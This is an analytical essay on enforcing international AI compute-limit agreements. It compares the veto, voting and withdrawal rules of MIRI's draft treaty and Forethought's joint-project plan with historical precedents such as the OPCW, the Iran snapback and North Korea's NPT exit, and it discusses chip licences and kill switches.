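Before the members of an agreement can suspend another member, they have to establish that it broke the rules and agree on a response. They can usually do both over the objections of a minor AI power. But the United States could block the others at almost every step under both MIRI's draft agreement to limit AI and Forethought's plan for a joint project. China could do the same under the MIRI draft.

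### What happened, whether it was a breach, and what follows

In the ten-state case, inspectors first have to establish the facts of the run. Somebody must then decide whether those facts put the home state in breach, and the members choose a response only after that. Engineers can answer the factual questions and lawyers can judge whether there was a breach, but governments have to choose the response because they will have to carry it out.

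Finding a breach and choosing a response are easy to confuse if a council decides them in one vote. An ally of the developer's home state might accept that the training run took place but think a chip embargo too dangerous. If the only motion covers both, the ally has to vote against the finding in order to oppose the embargo, and its vote will look like doubt about the evidence.

Syria's critics got further by separating the finding of a breach from the decision on how to punish it. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own secretariat identify attackers. Russia could still protect Syria from UN sanctions, but it could no longer prevent an official finding. The secretariat's investigators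 produced the finding on Ltamenah that led to Syria's suspension.

Iran's case divided in a similar way in September 2026. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for allegedly failing to meet its inspection duties, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the Council's sanctions committee for Iran had no chair at the time.

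### Evidence that a government cannot show

Satellites can find a large data centre and measure its heat, but they can't reliably show whether it is training a model, because 10,000 H100s give off much the same heat when they are answering customers' questions. Inspectors need access to the chips, logs or staff to tell the difference. They would have that access at declared sites, so a government that wanted to cheat would probably use an undeclared one. The first clue would then come from an intelligence agency or an employee.

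Agencies are reluctant to publish what they know, because doing so can reveal how they found out. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017 or explain its reasoning until November 2018. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty. NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding in December 2018, more than four years after the accusation.

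The MIRI draft would make agencies even more cautious. Scher and colleagues expect the members' intelligence services to supply much of the evidence to the agreement's Coalition Technical Body, which would pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Britain reported a hidden Chinese data centre, China would learn what Britain knew. Another provision requires the technical body to protect state secrets, but the draft does not reconcile the two requirements. The draft also protects whistleblowers' names, although a report about a site with thirty employees may reveal who wrote it. Britain would probably share its intelligence directly with the United States instead, so the technical body would have less evidence of its own.

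An agency can reduce the risk by telling inspectors where to look. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board saw American satellite images of two undeclared sites in North Korea and called on the country to let inspectors in. The images persuaded other governments, but North Korea refused to admit the inspectors and announced a month later that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some disagreements about whether a breach occurred would be in good faith. Suppose the logs show that 10,000 H100s ran for 50 hours. If the chips worked at half their nominal speed, the run used 9 × 10²³ FLOP and was legal, but at 60% it used 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP and broke the cap. Scher and colleagues also set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, so a developer that reused part of an old model could argue about which limit applied.

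In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A run that was legal on Monday might be over the limit by Wednesday. If the Council then let the change lapse, the members would have to decide whether the run had broken the rules.

Forethought proposes a much higher threshold, 10²⁷ FLOP, but a vaguer test. Members could train above that threshold with the project's approval if oversight showed that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Two competent laboratories might well disagree about whether a particular model had that ability.

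### Delay, error and pretext

Checking the evidence gives the developer time to finish its run, but acting on the first alarm would punish many innocent states. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 large data centres, one of which is cheating. Their instruments catch a cheat 80% of the time and wrongly flag an honest site 1% of the time. On average, they would get about two false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so only about 29% of alarms would be correct.

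If the inspectors add a second, independent check of the same quality and act only when both agree, they will be right about 97% of the time. They will also catch the cheat only 64% of the time. The members could reasonably treat one alarm as grounds for an inspection and require a second before imposing a penalty. (The figures are invented, and real checks are rarely independent, because a government that fools one instrument has probably thought about the others.)

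An accuser may also have its own reasons to believe weak evidence. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence to the Security Council about Iraq's alleged banned weapons. UN inspectors in Iraq at the time had found no stockpiles, and neither did the United States and its allies after they invaded the next month. In an AI agreement, a leading power could gain a month's advantage from an accusation that shut down a rival's data centres, even if a panel later rejected the accusation.

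### An accusation against the United States

Suppose China concludes that an American government laboratory is training a model above the cap at an undeclared site. Under the MIRI draft, China notifies the United States, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think that even five may be too many. In five days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap.

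If China is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Executive Council to intervene. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus.

| Step | Rule in the MIRI draft | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Acknowledge in 36 hours and explain in five days | Send an empty answer |
| Inspection of the suspected site | Council consensus, then access within 24 hours | Vote no, or refuse to approve the inspectors |
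| Finding of a violation | The Council decides | Vote no |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | The Council decides, after a finding | Vote no |
| Amendment of the agreement | Council consensus | Vote no |
| Protective Action by China | Credible evidence, with a review by the Council afterwards | Ask for a finding of misuse, which China can block |

The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions but does not define the word, so China could argue that a finding only reacts to a complaint and does not need consensus. That argument would not help China in a council of two, where one vote against one is not a majority. The procedure works the same way if the United States accuses China. Any other party accused of a breach would have no veto, but a friendly member of the Council could block a finding against it.

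China could use some powers without a vote. Each Council member can veto decisions by the technical body, which has to approve every transfer of AI chips. Inspectors from both countries must also give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. China could therefore hold up chip deliveries to American data centres and every mid-sized American training project until the United States opened the suspected site. These may be the most useful penalties in the draft, but they are open to abuse because neither country needs evidence to use them.

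The draft's last resort is a "Protective Action". Any party with credible evidence may sabotage, seize or destroy the facilities behind a forbidden project if milder measures are not enough, or immediately in an emergency. An accused great power could therefore veto an inspection but not an air strike on its facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before using force, but a deadlocked Council would never issue one.

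### The fifteen-seat council in the earlier draft

An earlier version gave no state a veto over findings. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would always have seats, and the parties would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and a majority could order an inspection, find a violation or call for sanctions.

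With all 15 members voting, the United States would need seven others to vote with it to defeat a finding. It also could not prevent a Council meeting by staying away alone, because the quorum is ten, so six members would have to stay away.

The accused could still interfere by rejecting inspectors, who would need its approval, as in the later draft. It could also block any amendment, because a single negative vote by any party defeats one. If the Council found the United States in breach and the other members then tried to add an expulsion clause, the United States could block it.

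Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that power over the agreement should reflect power over AI, and that a few states can change the rules faster than many. The United States and China would probably accept their version more readily, but the earlier one is much more likely to lead to a finding of breach when the evidence points to either country.

### Counting votes in the Forethought project

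The United States would also have a veto under the Forethought proposal, although it is not described as one. Votes are allocated by equity, of which the United States holds 52 points out of 100, the other eight founders hold 15 together, and countries in good standing hold 10. Later investors can buy the remaining 23. A two-thirds vote is needed for major decisions, which include enforcing the rules, amending the treaty and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing.

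If all 100 points carry votes, two-thirds is just under 67. Everyone except the United States has 48 points combined, so they cannot enforce anything against it. The United States and the other founders together have exactly 67 and can act without anybody else. If one of the eight smaller founders is accused and votes no, the United States and the other seven have about 65.1 points, assuming the eight have equal shares, and need a little support from investors or countries in good standing.

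The result changes if companies, which have no votes, buy the shares on offer. If they buy all 23 points, only 77 points carry votes, and the American share of 52 points is 67.5% of the voting total.

| Who votes in favour | All 100 points carry votes (66.7 needed) | Companies hold 23, so 77 carry votes (51.3 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52, fails | 52, passes |
| The United States and the other eight founders | 67, passes | 67, passes |
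| Everyone except the United States | 48, fails | 25, fails |

The United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes once companies held 22 points. It might have two-thirds from the start, because the 23 points go on sale in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes. Its share could be even higher, because Forethought would give seats on the governing board only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and it is unclear how most countries in good standing would cast their 10 points. If they cast none and companies held all 23, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or nearly 78%.

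The proposal's summary, but not its draft treaty text, says that major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States would then always need five other founders to punish anyone. *Lit review of some international organisations* calls this a concurrent majority, because separate groups must each agree. The rule protects the smaller founders from the United States, but it does not help them act against it, since they would still have only 48 points. It also lets any four founders protect a fifth country from punishment.

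Leaving out the accused's vote would change much more. Without the United States, 48 points remain and 32 are enough. The eight other founders have 15 points and need 17 more from investors and countries in good standing. A single investor with more than 16 points could block them, so if China had bought that many, a case against the United States might depend on China's vote. The founders' rule would at least prevent China from convicting the United States without the support of six American allies.

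Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries are supposed to have real influence over a small number of decisions, including enforcement, while the United States runs the project day to day. In practice, the other countries could influence enforcement against each other, but not against the United States.

### Taking away the accused's vote

The simplest remedy is to bar the accused member from voting. The League of Nations' expulsion clause did this, and the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. The Council has rarely applied that rule in recent decades, partly because nobody can force a permanent member to admit that it is a party to a dispute. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by naming the accused in the formal notice of breach and automatically suspending its vote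 on that case.

A consensus body can get the same result by ignoring the accused's objection, a rule known as consensus minus one. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE, adopted the rule in January 1992, when Yugoslavia was breaking up in war. It let the other members respond to "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations without the consent of the state concerned, but only with political steps outside that state's territory. That July, they suspended Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. It returned in November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević lost power.

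The rule worked against Yugoslavia because no ally was willing to object, and even Russia accepted the suspension. A single ally's objection is enough to block a suspension. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Belarus would almost certainly have blocked any attempt to suspend Russia from the OSCE under the same rule.

Neither remedy suits a council of two. If China accuses the United States and the United States cannot vote, China decides the case alone. The MIRI council would need several more members before it could fairly exclude the accused from the vote. In the 15-seat version, the other 14 could decide by eight votes, so an accuser would have to persuade seven other governments.

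### Penalties that need no vote

An agreement can also impose a penalty automatically and let the members vote only on whether to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. A participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because they needed that resolution to pass, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it.

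France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in August 2025. The Council failed to adopt the resolutions that would have kept the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned, arguing that the three European countries had lost the right to complain through their own violations and that the relevant Council resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The British representative told the Council that the process followed the resolution and was complete, according to a United Nations transcript.

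A similar argument had defeated the United States in 2020, when it tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. The resolution did not specify whether a state that had stopped complying with the deal could still use the deal's penalties, and it gave no court the authority to decide.

The dispute has made the sanctions harder to supervise. At the Council's first meeting after the snapback, in December 2025, members disagreed about whether they could legitimately meet on the subject at all (UN News, 2025). The Council had to vote again in March 2026 before it could hold a debate, and 11 of the 15 members voted in favour. Russia and China then rejected all eight candidates proposed for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's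 *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions were still binding on every UN member.

The snapback therefore prevented a veto of the penalty but not of the arrangements needed to enforce it. The automatic hold in the illustrative clause for the ten states is less exposed to this problem because its main effect is to stop the other members' chip deliveries, which each government can do through its own export controls, without a committee or a chair. The clause still needs rules on who may give notice, whether the accuser's own breaches disqualify it, and when the right to give notice ends. A 30-day delay like the one in the Iran deal would be far too long.

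### An independent panel

A panel of people who do not represent governments can decide the facts and whether there was a breach, while the members decide only how to respond. The panel's finding should stand unless a large majority of members votes to reject it, so the accused cannot block it alone. The panel should also see intelligence in private, but rely on it only if the inspectors can confirm it or the accused has had some chance to answer it. The accused may have a good explanation for a suspicious building, but can offer it only if told which building is in question.

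The accused member may still be able to block the panel's appointment. At the World Trade Organization, a panel ruling that nobody appeals takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes against it. The United States could not veto rulings, but from 2017 it blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019. A losing state can now keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

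The illustrative clause has the same weakness, because a home state could keep the panel empty until the 30-day hold expired and never face suspension. The members should appoint the panel before any dispute arises, let panellists serve until they are replaced, and have an outside official fill any vacancy that lasts more than, say, ten days.

Hostile governments have accepted such an arrangement before. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has decided thousands of claims since 1981, has nine members. Each government picks three, and an outside authority chooses the other three if the two sides cannot agree on them. But those claims were about money, and the deal that created the tribunal set aside Iranian funds to pay successful American claimants. A ruling that the United States had trained a secret model would be much harder to enforce.

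### South Africa and the credentials route

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly suspend a member that is already the target of Security Council enforcement action (Article 5) and expel one that has persistently violated the Charter's principles (Article 6). Both steps require a recommendation from the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it. The UN has never used either article.

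In October 1974, ten of the Council's 15 members voted to recommend expelling South Africa over apartheid and its occupation of Namibia. France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed the resolution. But the Assembly had already refused to accept the South African delegates' credentials, the documents showing that they represented their government. On 12 November the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that this refusal barred the delegates from the rest of the session. The Assembly upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions.

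South Africa remained a member of the UN but did not take part in the Assembly again until 1994. The legal basis for excluding it was poor. The UN's legal counsel had advised in 1970 that rejecting credentials to keep a member out would amount to suspending it without meeting the conditions in Article 5. Most of the Assembly thought the cause justified rejecting South Africa's credentials, but a majority could use the same method against another member for worse reasons.

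Rejecting a government's credentials would not work against the strongest members under either AI draft. On the MIRI council, no majority can outvote the United States or China. In the Forethought project, accepting credentials would probably be an ordinary decision, which the United States can make alone with its 52 of 100 votes. It could use credentials to exclude the Netherlands, but the other eight founders could not use them to exclude the United States. The drafters should state that a vote on credentials may decide only who represents a government, not whether its state may take part.

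### Whether great powers would join without a veto

The usual objection to all these remedies is that the United States and China would not sign an agreement that let others rule against them. History mostly supports this objection. At the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter, the American senator Tom Connally told smaller states that they could defeat the veto but that doing so would tear up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy to make the point.

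Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, gave the United States 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* assumes that the United States would not accept less influence than the 52% the paper proposes. An unfair procedure may also be better than a fair one if only the unfair one would bring in both leading powers.

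The United States, China and Russia have already given up a veto over inspections by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. However, no state has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the Convention's, but under their draft an inspection goes ahead only if the Council agrees by consensus.

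A veto that protects a country from wrongful conviction also protects a rival that cheats. Let *q* be the chance that a rival cheats and escapes through its veto, and *H* the harm this would do. Let *r* be the chance that, without a veto, the other members wrongly convict one's own country, and *C* the resulting harm to it. A government should prefer an agreement without vetoes if *qH* is greater than *rC*. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view of superintelligence must think *H* is enormous, which makes the two vetoes in MIRI's draft difficult to justify. A government that mainly fears losing a commercial lead could prefer an agreement with vetoes, particularly if it distrusts the other voters.

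The veto could also expire. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States accepted generous voting rights in Intelsat for an interim period and agreed to renegotiate them later. Even in that period, important decisions needed at least 12.5 points from other members in addition to the American vote. From 1973 the definitive agreements capped the US share at 40%. Forethought similarly proposes replacing its interim treaty within five years of the first AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But the United States might need its partners far less after building AGI than it did after launching satellites. A reduction in its votes should therefore take effect on a date fixed at signing, without further negotiation.

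The best chance of a compromise is probably to limit what the veto covers. The United States and China could keep it for expulsion and for any use of force in the agreement's name. They would give it up for inspections, for the panel's findings and for short holds on chip deliveries, where a mistake does less harm and the members can correct it. Neither country has shown any sign of accepting even this. If they did, the other members would still have an official finding and control of their own chip exports after a veto of expulsion, and they could continue without the member in breach under a new agreement.

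## Withdrawal clauses and control of the chips and models left behind

A state that expects the other members to remove it can leave first. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969 when the other members were about to suspend it, and Russia gave notice in 2022 on the day the Assembly voted against its membership. Neither state took anything the Council needed to recover, but a state leaving an AI agreement could keep thousands of chips and a trained model, and the agreement's cap would stop applying to it once its membership ended.

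The illustrative clause for the ten states has this gap. If the other members end a state's membership, the cap and the inspections bind it for another five years, but the clause does not mention a state that withdraws. Suppose the agreement also let members leave on four months' notice. If the inspectors reported the home state's run on 1 March and the state gave notice the next day, it would leave on 2 July, about nine months before the others could have removed it, and the five-year rule would not apply. The drafters could close the gap by also applying that rule to any state that withdraws after inspectors have reported a breach.

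A stricter rule would keep an accused state in the agreement until its case was over. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a member that is fighting a war when its 12 months' notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the war ends. The rule is untested because no member has withdrawn and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

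Members could also leave if the agreement had no exit clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from such a treaty if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must give at least 12 months' notice. That is longer than many exit clauses require, but the ten states would have to argue about what they had intended while one of them was already leaving.

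### Twelve months or four

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a phrase borrowed from earlier arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems after it leaves. It must also place every cluster larger than 16 H100s and its advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. MIRI considers departing states unusually dangerous because the members would probably hold most of the world's AI hardware.

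Other articles limit what a state could build up before leaving. The Council may cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling, and must consider the risk of withdrawal before it approves transfers of chip-making equipment. But the Council acts by consensus, so a departing United States or China could block every proposed destination for its chips unless it lost its seat when it gave notice. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the treaty's agency.

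Finke worries about a state that never joined the agreement. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a limit on training compute, and that an outsider, once far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. He thinks members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, although the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt would take 12 months. By his account, four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010, which makes it short but not unusual.

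| | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Main danger | The state that leaves | A state that never joined |
| Use of the notice period | Inspectors remove or disable the leaver's chips | Members wait briefly, then resume training |
| Chips after exit | Handed over or made inoperable | The leaver keeps them |
| Pressure after exit | Sanctions, sabotage or force | Mostly damage to reputation |
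| Length of the agreement | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |

A long notice period protects the remaining members from a state that leaves, but a short one lets members respond sooner to an outsider. With 12 months' notice in Finke's scenario, the outsider could finish its data centre and train for eight months before any member was free to respond. With Finke's four months' notice in the MIRI scenario, a withdrawing state could wait until July and then start training on chips that nobody had touched. Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips. If they could, a withdrawing state would gain much less from a short notice period.

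Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, a 1922 agreement on the size of warships that allowed nobody to leave for about 14 years. However, when Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, the treaty expired for everyone at the end of 1936. The same rule would be a serious flaw in a training cap, because one state could end the restraints on all the others.

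Inspectors may not need 12 months to disable a departing state's chips. The MIRI draft gives members only 120 days at the start to find, register and consolidate their large clusters, and inspectors should already know where those clusters are by the time a state leaves. The other eight months mainly allow for a state that cooperates slowly. The ten states could therefore set the notice period by the reason for leaving. A state could leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a site able to exceed the cap and the state faced no accusation itself. In all other cases, the notice period would be 12 months. As after a breach, though, it would be better for the members to raise the cap together than to leave one by one.

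### Would a great power accept these terms?

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one reader called its withdrawal terms unrealistic. The reader doubted that a superpower would give an institution power it could never take back, and noted that the Soviet Union rejected a plan for international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. American politicians might also suspect China of proposing the agreement to slow the United States down.

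One drafter replied that they had little confidence in the particular terms and expected governments to negotiate them heavily. But they thought the objection overlooked that the draft was written for a situation in which at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. They argued that leaving would not be very attractive, because members could use AI chips to run existing models, while a state that refused to join or left would either have no chips or risk having the members disrupt its AI projects.

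This reply is more convincing for a country that imports its chips than for the United States, whose companies design most of them. It also depends on leaders staying worried about the danger. A government is most likely to withdraw when a new president thinks the danger was exaggerated, so the terms would have to work against a state that no longer accepted the reasons for joining.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

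North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has done so twice. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea first gave notice on 12 March 1993, during the dispute over its two undeclared sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, with one day of the notice period left.

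In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It reasoned that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Other governments doubted that a state could resume a notice almost ten years old, but even a new three-month notice given in January would have run out in April. The parties have never collectively decided whether North Korea is still a member, and Finke notes that many of them do not recognise its withdrawal.

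North Korea continued its nuclear weapons program despite the dispute over its membership. It had about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had kept under seal since the 1990s, and during 2003 it said it had extracted their plutonium. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and demanded that it return to the treaty, but North Korea has since carried out five more tests.

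The notice period was useful in 1993 because it gave diplomats three months to negotiate while North Korea remained a party. A longer period would probably have done little in 2003, when the inspectors had already gone and the government had access to the fuel. This supports MIRI's requirement that a withdrawing state give up its chips during the notice period, though North Korea would surely have refused an equivalent demand for its fuel. The dispute over dates is easier to prevent. An AI agreement should provide that a suspended notice lapses and that a new notice restarts the full period. Otherwise, under Finke's clause, a state could serve 119 days, suspend its notice, and keep the right to leave almost overnight.

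### What a leaver still owes

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. Withdrawal does not affect rights, duties or legal situations already created by performing the treaty. If a developer's home state withdrew in July, it would therefore remain responsible for a training run that breached the treaty in March, but would have no responsibility under the treaty for another run in August. Because the treaty can provide otherwise, its drafters can include duties that continue after withdrawal, such as a five-year cap or an obligation to return chips.

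Nuclear suppliers have long tried to keep a claim on what they supply. If a state breaks the rules on a project that the IAEA has assisted, and does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Agency's Board may call for the return of the material and equipment supplied for it. This power covers only Agency projects, not reactors a country builds for itself, and the Agency has no force to carry out a return. North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so no supplier could ask for it back.

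In 2009 the Security Council encouraged governments to put a broader right into their export contracts, allowing the supplier to demand the return of equipment, and of any nuclear material made with it, if the buyer withdrew from its inspection agreement or violated it. Chip contracts could include the same term, or exporters could lease chips and remain their owners. The supplier would then have a clear legal claim, but collecting 10,000 chips from an unwilling government would still be difficult. Returning a model trained on them would be of little use because the state could keep a copy.

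Scher and colleagues rely on Article XII of their draft to restrain a state that has left. Except in an emergency, members would start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A member that then used sabotage or force would have to publish its target and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the operation to annex territory or overthrow a government.

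The article has less legal force against a former member than the draft implies. Parties promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it, but a state that has left is no longer a party. The draft also invokes the right of self-defence, but most international lawyers would not accept that this right covers attacking a data centre unless an armed attack was at least imminent. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, and the United States, China or Russia could veto similar measures against itself.

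### Stopping deliveries and disabling installed chips

The simplest way to control a party that leaves the agreement is to stop selling it chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, rates export controls as deployable now. It cites an assessment that they have been mostly successful, although some chips still reach restricted countries through intermediary countries.

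An embargo leaves the installed chips running, although MIRI expects a non-member's stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. If a tenth of them failed each year (an invented rate), half would still be working after six and a half years. Better algorithms could more than make up for the loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If researchers kept up that historical pace, a stock that shrank by a tenth over a year would end the year with 2.7 times its original effective computing power.

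To stop a training run within a month, the other members have to disable chips a withdrawing state already has, which they could do with an expiring licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a pause button for chips already in use. One regulator could issue the licence, but Scher and colleagues suggest that new chips could require approval from several parties, who would withhold it if the owner's state withdrew.

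Governments could also install kill switches. Scher and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches in the joint project's data centres, mainly to guard against the United States seizing the project. It does not specify how many of the nine would have to agree. If any one could act alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in bad faith, the project would have a nearly 9% chance each year of losing its data centres that way. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block any shutdown.

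A kill switch needs a signal to shut a chip down, so a government could keep its chips running by disconnecting them. Under a licence, chips stop unless they receive new approvals, so the same government would have to obtain those approvals or break the chips' security. But an innocent operator's chips also stop if the approvals don't arrive.

Stopping chips does not prevent a state from taking a model and running it elsewhere. Forethought therefore proposes to encrypt the joint project's model weights and divide control of them among the nine founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. One established method is to split the key into nine shares, so that any six can rebuild it but five reveal nothing about it. If the United States left with its one share, it could not unlock a stored copy. But a model has to be unlocked to run, so the host of the data centre might copy the weights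 from the chips' memory. Keeping the weights encrypted in memory would depend on the same kind of secure hardware as the licences.

Scher and colleagues also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. If the home state's developer trained its models in Norway, for example, Norway could cut the power without entering the home state. This control is the least technical, but it gives the host a lot of influence. Norway might refuse to act against an ally, or seize the chips for itself. The United States and China would probably also object to having their most important computers in a third country that could inspect or disable them.

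### Five parties, three approvals and a 30-day licence

Suppose Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom agree on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Every AI chip in the five countries needs a new licence every 30 days, and three of the five governments must sign it. Each government holds a secret signing key, and each chip can check the signatures. The licence includes the chip's serial number and the dates it covers, so an operator cannot use it on another chip or after it expires.

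A licence for 10,000 H100s in Canada starts on 1 March and expires at the end of 30 March. On 10 March inspectors find that a Canadian developer is using the chips for a run that will exceed the cap, and Canada refuses to stop it. The other four governments have to decide whether to sign the next licence.

| Chips in | Governments that sign | Signatures | On 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, in breach | Canada | 1 | The chips stop |
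| Canada, in breach | Canada and France | 2 | The chips stop |
| Canada, in breach | Canada, France and Japan | 3 | The chips keep running |
| United Kingdom, in compliance | United Kingdom and Germany | 2 | The chips stop |

Canada could still use the chips for another 20 days after the discovery, enough to perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times the cap. A 30-day licence therefore limits how long a departing country can keep using the chips, but it does not stop the run that started the dispute. A one-day licence would allow only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP more, but if a cyberattack kept three governments from signing one day, AI services in all five countries would fail the next.

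Limiting the number of operations each licence allows does not solve this. The five governments could license each cluster for less than 10²⁴ operations at a time, but 10,000 H100s use that many in about two days even when they only answer customers' questions. Counting operations doesn't distinguish training from ordinary use, so the chip or an inspector would have to do so.

Requiring three signatures is a compromise. If a licence needed only two, Canada could keep its chips running with one ally, but if it needed all five, any government could shut down another's chips by refusing to sign. A higher threshold also makes accidental lapses more common. If each government independently failed to sign one month in 20, a three-signature licence would lapse in about 0.1% of months and a five-signature licence in about 23%.

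Licences could make leaving the agreement much less attractive. In the earlier example, expulsion took away benefits worth 10 but gave the state freedom from the cap worth 7, so the threat deterred only gains of up to 1.5. If licences stopped most of the expelled state's chips and reduced the value of that freedom to 1, the threat would deter gains of up to 4.5, with half of all breaches still punished. The same reasoning applies to a state that withdraws, provided the agreement ends licences when membership ends. The agreement should also specify whether the other members must keep signing licences during the notice period. They could reasonably make each renewal depend on the state's cooperation with inspectors.

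### What does not work yet

No group of rival governments is known to have operated such a licence. Software might provide a weak version of one fairly soon. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support licences within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The chips would need certain common security features, such as protection against reinstalling old firmware. According to the report, attacks on the system would be possible but perhaps expensive, and difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles may deter a smuggler more than a government. Scher and colleagues also point out that owners could decline the update.

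Stronger versions need new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates hardware-enforced licences as still requiring research and development. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which favours the technology, acknowledges that it faces "significant technical challenges". Scher and colleagues think two to five years is realistic for mechanisms that could resist secret cheating by a capable state. They hope that fitting these mechanisms to existing chips would take another one or two years if the members already knew where the chips were.

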